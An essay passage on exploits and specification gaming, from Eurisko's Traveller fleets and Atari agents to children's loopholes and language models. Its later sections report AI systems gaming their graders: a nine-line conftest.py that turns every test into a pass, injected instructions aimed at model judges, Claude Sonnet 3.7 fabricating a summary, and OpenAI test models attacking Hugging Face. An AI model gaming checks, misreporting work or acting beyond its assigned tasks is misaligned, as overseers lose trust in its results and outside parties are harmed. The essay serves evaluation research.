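The guide also tells Dungeon Masters not to let players create endless wealth by combining spells, or attack helpless creatures to set off abilities meant for combat. Some players carry a bag of rats to kill, because certain abilities work whenever a character kills something. More generally, the guide says the rules depend on everyone reading them in good faith and with the group's fun in mind. If a player keeps twisting them, the Dungeon Master should talk to that player away from the game.

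A referee can reject a trick that the designers never thought of, which a list of banned tricks can't do. But referees differ. The reviewer for PC Gamer would sometimes let one character wound another to trigger an ability, because it can make a good scene, and he doubts that people who enjoy the railgun will stop when asked. Such differences hardly matter among friends, but tournament competitors need to know in advance what the referee will allow.

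### Eurisko and the Traveller tournament

In July 1981 Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, won a national tournament for the science-fiction game Traveller. He had never played it before, and had designed his fleet with the help of a program called Eurisko. His 1983 paper *EURISKO* describes how the program worked.

Each competitor had an imaginary trillion credits to spend on warships. The rules ran to more than a hundred pages, and each ship had about 50 features to decide. With ten options each, that makes 10⁵⁰ possible designs, so nobody could test them all. The game's designers had concluded from a computer model that the best fleet was about 20 huge ships, and most competitors brought something similar.

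Lenat gave Eurisko a fleet of this kind to start from. The program changed it, at first randomly, and simulated battles between different versions. After each battle, it compared the two fleets and proposed general rules that would have favoured the winner. It checked these rules against earlier battles and used the ones that matched them to guide its next changes. In *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, the journalist George Johnson (1984) puts the total at about 10,000 battles.

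The resulting fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small missile weapons. In a typical battle, the first exchange of fire left the opponent with 15 of 20 ships and Lenat with 81. After four exchanges, the opponent had 1 ship left and Lenat had 46.

Eurisko had also found odd details in the rules. A hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, such as from 370 people to 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 on board, so the 100 left after the first hit were still enough. The fleet also had one tiny ship that almost nothing could hit. If the battle went badly, Lenat could leave this ship in front while the others withdrew for repairs, then start again. He explained this to his opponent in the final, who did some calculations and surrendered.

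Lenat called the discoveries loopholes and thought few of them would apply to a real navy. They were exploits, since each rule worked as written. Another competitor came second with a similar but less extreme fleet.

The organisers decided to change the rules. Housman (1982), in *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications*, drafted a list of repairs, several of which were aimed at tactics that had worked for Lenat:

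| Tactic in 1981 | Proposed repair |
|---|---|
| Missiles that weigh nothing and never run out | Give them weight and limit how long a ship can fire |
| Small ships that opponents can't hit | Let a roll of 12 always hit a fighter |
| One large group of weapons that loses strength only gradually | Remove most such groups at the first hit |
| Withdrawing damaged ships to repair them | Ban repairs |

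Two readers pointed out possible problems in comments on the draft. One thought a new rule on concentrated fire might let a player hide an enormous warship between two small fighters. The other expected a new rule on damage to cause disputes. The draft doesn't show which changes the organisers adopted, though Lenat confirms that they banned repairs.

He entered again in 1982 and won with nearly the opposite fleet, in which most of the ships were very fast and had no armour. The new rules had made many of Eurisko's specific findings useless, but they had also opened other loopholes. Some of its general findings still held, including that the best value for almost any feature was close to the extreme but not at it.

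Lenat told George Johnson that the organisers had announced the final rules only about a week before the event. A week would not have been enough time for the program in the first year. After his second win, they said they would stop holding the tournament if he came back and won again, so he stayed away.

It is hard to say how much of this was the program's work. Lenat gave himself 60 per cent of the credit and Eurisko 40. After every 12 hours or so of computing, he went through the results, deleted rules he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. He wrote that neither of them could have won alone, but that all the innovative designs came from the program. His own account is almost the only evidence for this split, and sceptics later complained that he would not share the code. In November 2023 White_Flame, in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, reported finding the code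 in a public archive of Stanford files. The find makes it hard to argue that the program didn't exist, but it doesn't show how much Lenat contributed. Either way, the organisers had closed only particular loopholes, and their opponent still had a good method of finding new ones.

Eurisko also exploited its own scoring. It scored the worth of each of its rules of thumb, and the score rose when the rule produced valuable ideas. Lenat noticed one rule whose score kept climbing because all it did was find the most valuable new ideas and enter its own name as their creator. This is reward hacking, and a programmer has to repair the scoring to stop it.

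### Repairing a reward

In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. To help it learn, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it was rewarded during the half of each circle when it was heading towards the goal and lost nothing during the other half.

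Klassen (2016) uses this case in a set of lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, to explain the 1999 paper of the same name by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell. In a simple version, the bicycle starts at the first of four points in a row, with the goal after the fourth. Each move between points gives a reward of −1, and the final move to the goal gives 100. Going straight to the goal therefore earns 100 − 3 = 97.

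With an added bonus of 3 for each move forward between points, the straight route earns 106. But moving forward one point and back again earns (−1 + 3) − 1 = 1, and the agent can repeat this forever. After 107 repetitions it has earned more than the straight route would give it, so an agent that has learned to maximise its total will never reach the goal.

Ng and colleagues' repair, as mentioned earlier, is to pay only for changes in the value of a situation, which they call its potential. Let the four points have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. A move forward still earns a bonus of 3, but a move back now costs an extra 3. A move forward and back earns

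(−1 + 3) + (−1 − 3) = −2,

which is what it cost before there was any bonus. A longer loop gives the same result. If the agent goes from the first point to the third and back, the bonuses are +3, +3, −3 and −3, which again add up to zero.

The method also leaves the choice between routes unchanged. The bonuses along any route add up to the potential at the end minus the potential at the start, because everything in between cancels. If the goal also has a potential of 9, every route from the first point to the goal earns 9 extra points, so the best route is still the best. If each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by a factor γ, the bonus has to be γΦ(new) − Φ(old), where Φ is the potential. Ng and colleagues proved that adding this bonus doesn't change which policies are best.

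The same idea would have fixed the endless forestry in Civilization III. If planting a forest had used up the 10 units of production that felling it produced, players would have gained nothing by repeatedly planting and felling. This kind of repair works on loops the designers haven't thought of, unlike a longer delay at a particular cave.

Potential-based shaping guarantees that the bonus will not create a new problem, but it does not fix flaws in the original reward. If the original reward is the score in CoastRunners, circling the lagoon is already the best policy, and it will stay the best whatever potential the designers add.

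Most successes in training robots by reinforcement learning have used simpler bonuses that lack the guarantee, according to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a 2023 study of a simulated running robot. Earlier tests of potential-based bonuses had mostly used grids and other small problems.

### Looking for holes before release

Soren Johnson thinks designers often don't understand their own games until thousands of people have played them. A program that searches for exploits could give them some of that knowledge earlier. If the Traveller organisers had been able to run Eurisko on their draft rules, they might have found the new loopholes before the 1982 tournament. A video game studio can similarly train a learning agent on the game's score before release and watch what it does.

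Researchers have begun to look for exploitable flaws in the tests they give to AI systems. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchJack, a tool that does this for benchmarks that set AI agents tasks such as repairing software or using websites. BenchJack directs a coding agent to work out how a benchmark runs and grades its tasks, check the design for eight common kinds of flaw, and then write an exploit to get the highest score it can without doing the tasks. The exploit may use only information and actions that an AI system would have in a real test.

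Wang and colleagues ran it on ten popular benchmarks, where it found 219 flaws and produced working exploits for all ten. On nine of them, the exploits achieved nearly perfect scores without solving any tasks.

One of the benchmarks descends from SWE-bench, which has an agent fix real bugs in software and then runs tests on the repaired code. The tests run in the same enclosed environment as the agent's code. SWE-bench first restores a list of test files in case the agent has altered them. But the agent can add a new file called conftest.py, which the testing program loads automatically, and nine lines in that file can change every result to a pass.

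The designers of SWE-bench had protected the files on their list, much as Bungie slowed the enemies in the areas on its list. They could add conftest.py to the list, but an agent might then find another file that affects the results. Grading the code somewhere the agent can't reach would prevent this whole group of exploits. Wang and colleagues recommend this separation and give benchmark designers 30 questions to check before release.

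They also used BenchJack to repair benchmarks by repeatedly attacking them and patching the exploits it found. They tried this on four benchmarks that had no fundamental design flaws. At first almost every task could be exploited, but by the end fewer than 10 per cent could. In two of the four, WebArena and OSWorld, BenchJack could find no more exploits within three rounds.

These results are encouraging, but they only show what one tool could find. A more capable model might still find a loophole, as Eurisko did after the organisers had closed the ones they knew about. The other benchmarks may need a new design, because patches can't do much while an agent can interfere with its own grading. A referee doesn't fully solve the problem either. Some benchmarks use a language model to judge the answers, and an agent can write instructions into its answer that persuade the judge to give it a better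 mark. This is one of BenchJack's eight kinds of flaw.

AI companies have the same difficulty with the tasks they use for training. In August 2026 OpenAI published a report on an attack on another company, Hugging Face, by models OpenAI was testing. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, quotes OpenAI as saying that it had patched "a vast majority" of the reward hacks it had observed. OpenAI added that some could still slip through, especially as its training tasks became more complex and its models more capable.

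The statement doesn't make clear whether those patches removed single hacks or the flaws behind them, and it covers only the hacks that OpenAI noticed. Bungie heard about the second loot cave within a day because players eagerly told one another about it, but nothing similar prompts a model in training to publicise the hacks it finds.

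## Learning agents that exploit games

Researchers usually discover an agent's unintended strategy by watching it play, and then have to work out how the agent found it. This is easier with three programs from 2013 to 2019, because they were fairly simple and their developers described them in detail.

### A million points in Q*bert

In Q*bert, a 1980s arcade game, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their colours while avoiding enemies. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) used an evolution strategy, a technique from the 1970s, to train programs to maximise their scores in Q*bert and seven other Atari games.

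Each player was a neural network with about 1.7 million adjustable numbers. In every round, the method made 798 copies of the network, added small random changes to the numbers in each copy and had each copy play one game. It then averaged the 50 highest-scoring copies to produce the network for the next round. Higher-ranked copies counted for more, with the best supplying about 8 per cent of the average and the fiftieth about 0.02 per cent. The method used only the ranking of the final scores and did not track which moves had earned points.

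After ten hours of training on 400 processors, one network completed the first level and then jumped from platform to platform, apparently at random. The platforms began to blink and the score rose to nearly a million within the time limit, but the game did not move on to the second level. Chrabaszcz and colleagues didn't know why this happened.

The trick was unreliable. The same network used it in only eight of 30 test games that began slightly differently. Those eight games raised its average score to 263,242, far above what it earned in most games. Two more training runs with the same settings produced networks that averaged 16,673 and 5,137, so they had evidently not found the trick.

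Training also produced a different way to score without finishing the level. The agent waited at the edge of the pyramid until an enemy was next to it, then jumped off. The enemy followed and died too. The agent lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points for an extra one, so the agent could keep doing this.

### Pausing Tetris

*The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes a program that plays Nintendo games. Murphy presented it at a humorous conference but said the work was real. The program inferred an objective from a short recording of Murphy playing each game, rather than being given a score to raise.

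The NES has 2,048 bytes of general working memory, where a game stores facts such as the player's position and number of lives. The program relied on the assumption that winning means some of these values go up. A single value is often not enough to track progress. In Super Mario Bros., a player who finishes level 4 of world 1 continues to level 1 of world 2, so the level number falls. But the pair (world, level) rises from (1, 4) to (2, 1) if the program compares worlds before levels, just as words are alphabetized by their first letter before their second. The program searched Murphy's recording for lists of memory locations whose values rose in this sense, and gave more weight to lists whose values rose further between the beginning and the end.

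The program then looked for button presses that would raise them. It kept 40 possible continuations of the game, built mostly from ten-frame pieces of Murphy's own play, and tested them in an emulator. After committing to the ten frames that seemed to lead to the best futures, it replaced the worst continuations with random ones or altered copies of the best. An hour of computing produced about 16 seconds of play. The program had no policy to train, so it was not a learning agent in the usual sense, but like one, it varied its play at random and kept what scored well.

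Tetris players fit falling blocks together to complete rows. Murphy's program dropped the blocks quickly and badly, probably because each one earned a few points when it landed, and it never completed a row. Just before the next block would have ended the game, the program paused the game and never resumed. It could press pause because Murphy had used the same button in the recording to get through the menus.

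In Bubble Bobble, the program paused for about a thousand frames when its player was in danger, until a random continuation turned out well, then resumed and killed three monsters. Murphy suspects pausing even counted as slight progress, because a value that tracks the music kept rising.

The inferred objective left out things that a person would take for granted. At the start of one level, Mario jumped straight into a pit that was easy to avoid. According to Murphy, this happened because the objective did not include lives and dying only sent Mario back one screen. In a game based on The Karate Kid, the player has to reduce the opponent's health, but the program could only follow values that went up.

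It also found a fault in Super Mario Bros. Mario kills most enemies by landing on them, and the game treats any contact as a landing if Mario is moving downwards. Mario once bounced off one enemy towards the feet of another, began to fall just before they touched, and killed the enemy above him.

### Surfing on boxes

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues had two teams of agents play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and ramps. At each step, every hider gained 1 point if the whole team was out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker could see any of them. Seekers received the opposite score. For the first 40 per cent of each game, the seekers could not move and nobody scored, which gave the hiders time to prepare. Agents could grab objects or lock them in place, but earned no points for doing so.

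Baker and colleagues used reinforcement learning with self-play, in which the agents train against one another, so any improvement on one side makes the other side's task harder. New strategies appeared in this order:

| Games played, in millions | New strategy |
|---|---|
| 25 | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them |
| 100 | Seekers move ramps to the shelters and jump in |
| 110 | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them there |
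| 380 | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the shelter |
| Later | Hiders lock every box before they build |

Baker and colleagues had expected the third of these strategies to be the last. Quanta Magazine reports that the team foresaw chasing, hiding and fort building, but not riding on boxes, which they named box surfing. OpenAI, where most of them worked, wrote that "we did not know our environment supported" some of the strategies.

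Surfing was possible because agents could move by applying a force to themselves even when they were not on the ground. A seeker standing on a box could therefore grab it and push itself and the box along together, which a person standing on a crate can't do.

The hiders learned a defence, so no programmer had to patch the game. The defence was incomplete because teams of one or two hiders often had too little time to lock all the boxes. Teams of three locked 36 per cent more boxes than a lone hider.

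Packt Hub's summary of OpenAI's findings lists other surprises. Some hiders exploited contact physics to push ramps out of the play area. Some seekers shot upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. In rare cases, when there was no penalty for leaving the area, a hider took a box and ran away with it endlessly. In the main experiment, agents lost 10 points for going too far.

### Which of these are glitches?

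The definitions that players use for their own discoveries also sort most of these:

| Behaviour | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Making the platforms blink in Q*bert | Glitch | The game should have started the next level |
| Luring an enemy off the pyramid | Exploit | The fall, the points and the extra life work as designed |
| Pausing Tetris for ever | Exploit | The pause button works as designed |
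| Killing an enemy from below in Super Mario Bros. | Glitch | The game misjudges which character is on top |
| Running away with a box | Exploit | Moving and carrying work as designed, and the score lacks a penalty |
| Surfing on a box | Probably a glitch | Agents move in a way the programmers had not foreseen |

Surfing is the hardest to classify. Grabbing and moving both worked as programmed, so combining them could be called an exploit. But Baker and colleagues discuss surfing along with other "small inaccuracies in the design of the environment", which suggests it is a glitch. One could similarly argue about whether Link's fast backward walk in Zelda is an intended mechanic.

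It is also unclear whether surfing was specification gaming. Seekers are supposed to find hiders, and surfing helped them do it. Baker and colleagues count it among six stages of increasingly sophisticated play, but later in the paper they list it as an unwanted behaviour that future environments should prevent. They wanted agents to learn skills that would matter to people in a physical world, and by that standard a skill that depends on impossible physics is a failure. The Q*bert experiment tested how well a simple method could raise scores, so a million points from a fault in the game was partly a success.

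### What a list of cases can show

In 2018 Victoria Krakovna began a public list of specification gaming examples, which had about 30 entries at first and around 60 by 2020. Krakovna and colleagues compiled it from older lists and from cases that other researchers sent in. In one case, a simulated robot meant to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. In another, an agent being trained to grasp objects from human judgements of its attempts held its hand between the camera and the object, which fooled the person judging.

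Krakovna and colleagues argue that faults in simulators are relevant even to systems that act in the real world, because the underlying problem is a false assumption by the designer, which could be about anything. Someone who builds a program to direct traffic might assume, without thinking about it, that the software controlling the roads has no security holes.

The list is good evidence that specification gaming takes many forms. Saying that the designer should simply have closed the loophole is less convincing as a reply to 60 cases from different tasks than to one case. Krakovna and colleagues also write that the list demonstrates "the magnitude of the problem", but it can't show how often the problem occurs, because nobody counted the training runs in which agents did what their designers wanted.

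The selection of cases makes this worse, because a researcher has to notice the behaviour, find it interesting and report it. The list also includes only clear hacks, not merely poor solutions. A burning boat or a paused game of Tetris is memorable enough to pass from one list to another, but an agent that gains a little from a subtle flaw may go unnoticed. The list could therefore make specification gaming seem more or less common than it is.

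How often learning agents exploit games can only be estimated from experiments that also report failures. In Q*bert, the agent found the scoring fault in one of three training runs, and the network from that run could use it in eight of 30 games. These figures apply only to one method and one game.

### Searching without expectations

Most of these programs began by acting more or less at random and kept whatever happened to score well. They can therefore find strategies that a person's assumptions would rule out, since nothing in the method favours the finish line over the lagoon in CoastRunners. The method works best when even a clumsy first version of a strategy scores well. In Q*bert, for example, if an altered copy of the network made the platforms blink, it would have ranked at or near the top of its round, so its changes would have influenced the next network more than most.

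The method does poorly when the first steps toward a better strategy earn nothing. In Seaquest, another Atari game, the player's submarine has to surface for air. The evolved players dived to the bottom and fired left and right until they ran out of oxygen, which scored much more than a random player. A slightly altered copy that surfaced at the wrong moment would probably have scored less, so training stayed close to the bad strategy.

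Many of the speedrunners' best tricks would be even harder to find this way. The last step of the jump to the ending of Super Mario Bros. that threecreepio and others found requires 12 frames of particular button presses. Each frame allows 256 combinations of buttons, so there are 256¹², or about 8 × 10²⁸, possible sequences. Even if a billion of them worked, a random search would need roughly 10²⁰ attempts to hit one, and it would have received no reward for the earlier steps.

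People start a new game assuming that ladders are for climbing, spikes hurt and keys open doors. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much these assumptions help. They built a small game in which the player fetches a key and takes it to a door, then changed its appearance to remove one kind of clue at a time. The layout and the shortest route stayed the same. For each version, they recruited 120 people online and told them to finish as fast as possible, but not what the goal was.

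| Change to the game | Average minutes | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need a zigzag of key presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects appear as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects have misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| As with empty space disguised, but no two platforms or ladders match | 7.6 | 14.8 |
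| Decoy blocks hide where the objects are | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All clues to objects, platforms and ladders removed | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door. When the key and door were both drawn as plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did. In the last version, people moved around almost at random, and so many gave up that Dubey and colleagues more than doubled the pay. The average of 20 minutes probably understates how hard this version was, because it leaves out those who quit.

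Most of these changes barely affected the learning agent. Dubey and colleagues tested it on a smaller game because the full one was too hard for it, and they averaged only the successful training runs. The agent took about as long when the clues to objects, their meaning or the empty space were removed. It took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its type of neural network processes similar patches of an image in similar ways. But it needed about 4 million actions to finish a simple game that people finished in about 3,000.

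Expectations can also cause people to miss points. In a final test, Dubey and colleagues placed a robot and a princess on the screen and hid rewards in the empty space around them. All 30 people assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward. As in CoastRunners, the points lay where players who thought they knew the aim would not go. Calling the random agent better at the game would be unfair, though, because the people had good reason to think they had won.

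Experienced glitch hunters differ from these players because they have learned to doubt that walls are solid. They still rely on expectations, but these are about how programs behave. For example, an object list that overflows in one Mario game may well overflow in another.

### Why most game-playing AI misses glitches

Many game-playing programs could not use a speedrunner's glitch however long they searched. *We Call This Controller Skip* (Cook, Charity and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons, most of which concern how researchers set up the games.

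Researchers often give a program a short list of sensible actions, which can rule out exploits that human players use. Speedrunners of Resident Evil 7 change the frame rate limit in the settings menu during a run, but Cook and colleagues know of no AI agent that has been able to change a game's settings. Programs may also act too seldom to use a trick that depends on one exact frame. Super Mario Bros. runs at about 60 frames a second, but programs in a well-known AI competition made decisions only 25 times a second. Some competitions don't use the original game. Programs in the Pac-Man contests of the 2010s could not reach the level where the arcade game breaks down, because they played a version that researchers had written.

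The evolved Q*bert player could find a fault because it played the original Atari game. It chose an action only once every four frames, which ruled out any trick that needed finer timing, but this trick evidently worked without it.

Cook and colleagues also tried to have a program find a trick that speedrunners of Celeste Classic, a small platform game from 2015, call a spike jump. The game's spikes kill only a player who is moving towards them. A player can therefore come up through the spikes from below, touch the floor and jump off again. Touching the floor restores the player's ability to dash through the air.

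The program generated random button presses on every fifth frame, ran them on a practice level, measured the result and reset the level. It found the spike jump after a short series of attempts. The setup made the trick easier to find, since the level came from a game made to teach speedrunning techniques and the program began each attempt exactly where the trick was useful.

Cook and colleagues say that rediscovering a glitch differs from searching for a new one. To find a second way past the spikes, the program would have to avoid the first, but spike jumps are hard to forbid because players can perform them with many different timings and useless extra presses. They suggest rewarding only routes that are faster than the known trick, or running the program on levels that nobody has beaten. A person would still need to work out what a new glitch was useful for, and human players often can't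 see that at first.

### Language models as speedrunners

Large language models have read about video games before they play one, so they don't start from nothing as the Q*bert network did. In 2026 Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, in *SpeedrunBench*, tested how quickly such models could finish ten games or parts of them. They used three settings:

- Online, the model looks at the screen and chooses the next action or a few actions while the game runs.
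- Offline from scratch, it writes a complete list of button presses, replays it, learns when or whether it reached the goal, and tries again.
- Offline with a seed, it does the same but starts from a working route.

The offline settings resemble the making of a tool-assisted speedrun, and the model doesn't need to see the screen.

In the online test on Pokémon Blue, models had to earn the first gym badge, an early milestone. Claude Opus 5 did so in 160,021 frames, or about 44 minutes. GPT-5.6-sol took 283,474 frames and Grok 4.6 took 477,140, while Kimi K3 got stuck much earlier. The human record is about 40,435 frames, a little over 11 minutes, so the best model took about four times as long. The record run used no glitches, so they don't explain the gap. Part of the gap arose because Opus 5 lost all its Pokémon in battle twice and had to recover. These models date from the summer of 2026,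 and newer ones may be faster.

On simple levels, the models came much closer to human performance. GLM 5.2 nearly matched the human record of 37.6 seconds on the first level of Super Mario Land when it could test many versions of its route in each turn.

On the first level of SuperTux, an open-source game similar to Super Mario Bros., most models found much faster routes when they were not given one to start from. With a seed route of 9,498 frames, the best of eleven models had cut it only to 8,412 after 200 turns. Without the seed, three models never finished the level, but the other eight finished in between 1,844 and 2,405 frames. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for instance, needed 9,428 frames with the seed and 1,844 without it.

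Fujinuma and colleagues infer that a model with a working route makes small changes around it and keeps its basic plan, even when the plan is slow. The people who went straight to the princess also missed something because they already had a plan. More trial runs can make a model less likely to stick to its plan. When models started with another slow route on the same level, recorded by a person, and had no limit on trials per turn, some made much larger gains. One cut the deaths along the route from 13 to 2.

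Routes that were already good left less room for improvement. Given a 2003 tool-assisted run of Super Mario Bros., GPT-5.6-sol saved three frames, or a twentieth of a second, in 200 turns. In a separate test, an agent combined two nearly optimal runs into one that was 26 frames faster than the better of the two. Fujinuma and colleagues explain some of the gains in the slower runs, and those came mostly from removing mistakes such as lost battles and deaths. They don't report that any model discovered a new glitch.

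The researchers also compared Pokémon with Tuxemon, a similar but much less famous open-source game, to look for signs that models rely on what they have read. Starting from a seed run in each game, the best model improved the time by 24.4 per cent in Pokémon but only 5.9 per cent in Tuxemon, where four of the eleven models never reached the gym. Familiarity with Pokémon may explain the difference, but so may the seeds. The Pokémon seed was Opus 5's online run, which included two defeats, and the largest improvement came from avoiding one of them. The Tuxemon seed was a scripted route, which may have contained no mistake as easy to remove.

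## Breaking a task's intent knowingly, and with permission

A speedrunner who slips through a wall knows that the designers meant it to be solid, and has permission because the other players in the category have agreed to allow the trick. The AI agent steering the boat in CoastRunners had not been taught what a race was, and OpenAI had not agreed to let it ignore the race.

Some people break a task's intent knowingly but without permission. If a mother says she doesn't want to see anything on the floor, her child may pile the toys on the bed, knowing that she wanted them put away. Psychologists call this using a loophole. A child who misunderstood her might do the same, so it takes care to find out which children understood what she wanted.

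### How children learn to use loopholes

For *Loopholes, a Window into Value Alignment and the Learning of Meaning* (2021), Bridgers, Schulz and Ullman surveyed 260 US parents about 425 children aged 3 to 18. According to the parents, 45 per cent of the children were using loopholes at the time, and another 15 per cent had used them when younger. One parent told a child to do some reading, and the child read a single sentence. Another told a child to stop jumping on a couch, so the child moved to a different couch.

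On average, the parents thought children's use of loopholes began at 5.6 years, peaked at 7.4 and tapered off at 9.3. These ages depend on the parents' memories and on their ability to tell evasion from confusion. Some reported loopholes at age two, but Bridgers and colleagues think those children had probably misunderstood.

The researchers tested what children themselves understand by reading illustrated stories to 20 of them, aged 4 to 10, over video calls. Each child heard three stories, in which one character obeyed a parent, one disobeyed and one used a loophole. The children rated how much trouble each character would get into, from 0 for none to 3 for a lot. The younger half rated loopholes 0.61 points below disobedience, and the older half 1.16 points below. With ten children in each half, the difference between the age groups could be chance. But some of the older children described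 the trick precisely, including a ten-year-old who said of one character, "He kind of found a way to still do what he wanted".

The team later tested more children. *Learning Loopholes* reports four studies with 733 participants in all, and Scientific American's *Let Kids Be ‘Little Lawyers’* describes two of the experiments. In one, 108 children aged four to nine judged stories like those in the pilot. Four-year-olds expected using a loophole to cause as much trouble as open disobedience, while children from five to eight expected it to cause less. In the other, 140 children aged five to nine tried to invent loopholes. They improved between the ages of five and seven, and by eight they could do it reliably.

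Children also get better at irony, metaphor and lying at about this age, which all require separating what someone says from what they mean. The shared timing doesn't prove that one ability produces the other. But a child could hardly invent loopholes when asked without understanding the instruction, because a loophole has to fit its words and miss its purpose.

### Why people use loopholes instead of refusing

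Bridgers and colleagues also had 55 adults read short stories in which a child obeyed, disobeyed or found a loophole. On a scale from 0 to 3, the adults expected a loophole to bring 0.65 points less trouble than disobedience and to leave the parent 0.68 points less upset. They expected the parent to find it 0.77 points funnier. A loophole therefore lets children keep much of what they want with less trouble than disobeying would bring, partly because they can claim to have misunderstood.

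Adults use loopholes for similar reasons. The later paper *Loopholes* found that people use them mostly with equals or with those who have authority over them. People also expect others to use loopholes when two people want different things and refusing would have bad consequences. One of its examples comes from the Russian revolution of 1917, when officers ordered cavalrymen to block a march. The men lined up their horses as ordered, then sat still while the marchers ducked under the horses.

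This tolerance has limits. *Skirting the Sacred* (Parece, Bridgers and colleagues, 2023) found that intentional misunderstandings seem worse when they involve a moral violation.

Bridgers and colleagues sketch how a person might arrive at a loophole. The listener first works out what the speaker probably wants and considers how well that would suit them. If it would suit them badly, they look for other possible meanings and give more weight to the useful ones. Suppose the child thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the mother wants the toys put away and a 10 per cent chance that she only wants a clear floor. If putting them away is worth 1 to the child and moving them to the bed is worth 20, the weighted values are 0.9 and 2, so the toys go on the bed. (These numbers are invented, and the sketch was a plan for later research.)

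The boat's training had nothing like the first step, because the boat received a score for each action but no request that it could interpret correctly and then decide to evade. A speedrunner knows what the designers wanted but, unlike the child, does not need to pretend to be confused. Runners publish their tricks because the people whose opinion matters to them have already agreed to the rules.

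### What language models recognise

Bridgers and colleagues wrote in 2021 that machines do not wilfully misunderstand goals "any more than a bridge is being lazy by falling down". Murthy, Bridgers and colleagues similarly warn in *Comparing the Evaluation and Production of Loophole Behavior* that describing AI systems as exploiting loopholes is anthropomorphic. The bridge comparison fits the boat well, but it is less obviously right for language models, which learn from text full of requests and excuses and often write out their reasoning before they act.

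In one of the eight tests by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, a model had to complete a set of written tasks, but one of the files was empty. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 noticed that an article it had to summarise was missing. It then read the grading program, found that it checked only the format of the answers, and made up a summary in the right format. A person who did this would surely know that nobody wanted a summary of a missing article.

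Another of their tests doesn't depend on what the model writes about its reasons. The model acts as a customer service agent and has to send each customer a link for rating the conversation. The researchers compare how often it omits the link for angry and friendly customers. A model that omits it more often for angry customers is evidently using a prediction about the rating, but that isn't the same as recognising that the company wants to hear from both.

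They also varied how much the models reasoned. All six models in this comparison exploited the tests more at high effort than at low effort, though in three cases the difference was within the margin of error. If the exploits were thoughtless slips, more reasoning should have made them rarer. But the two Claude models exploited the tests at least as often with no reasoning at all, so the exploits can't all have come from deliberation.

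In 2025 Bondarenko and colleagues had reasoning models play chess against a strong engine and found them exploiting the way the task was set up. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues describe that experiment as a single toy setting, and built their eight tests partly to cover more ordinary work.

Models' written reasoning often contains words that suggest they know they are breaking a task's intent. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes OpenAI models in training that planned to "fudge" a result or "circumvent" a check. One looked for the "simplest hack", though programmers also call a quick, legitimate fix a hack. Rogero cites a study by Kunvar Thaman in which 72 per cent of reward-hacking episodes included a written rationale, which Thaman takes to mean that models often present exploits as legitimate problem-solving.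 If a model really treats an exploit as legitimate, it isn't knowingly breaking the task's intent, even if it explains the method clearly.

A better test is whether a model follows human instructions or the grader when the two conflict. Rogero describes an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI, ran such a test on the model o3 after training it to hold particular beliefs about what users, developers and the grader preferred. The model strongly favoured the grader, and did so more as training went on. This resembles the child who understands the request but acts on something else, though implanted beliefs may work differently from those a model acquires in ordinary training.

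*OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were trying to cheat on a test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes agents that joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor, told Nolan that the models had never strayed from the goal of doing well on the test. Unlike the boat, the models seem to have known that they were breaking the task's intent, but they seem to have had no more permission to do so than the child with the toys.

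### Asking models not to cheat

Telling a model what the user wants should stop any hacking that results from a misunderstanding. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried this in 2025 by adding different requests to a prompt. Rogero reproduces the results:

| Addition to the prompt | Share of attempts with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 95% |
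| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

All five rates are multiples of 5 per cent, which would fit 20 attempts with each prompt. If that is right, the rise from 80 to 95 per cent represents three attempts and could easily be chance. The table is therefore poor evidence that asking for the intended method increases hacking, but much better evidence that none of these requests came close to stopping it. By contrast, most runners who enter a glitchless category stop using glitches, and the few who still use them have to hide it.

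Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues had more success with instructions. Forbidding particular exploits substantially reduced the rate of exploits, as did giving the model a way to abandon a task it couldn't complete, but neither eliminated them.

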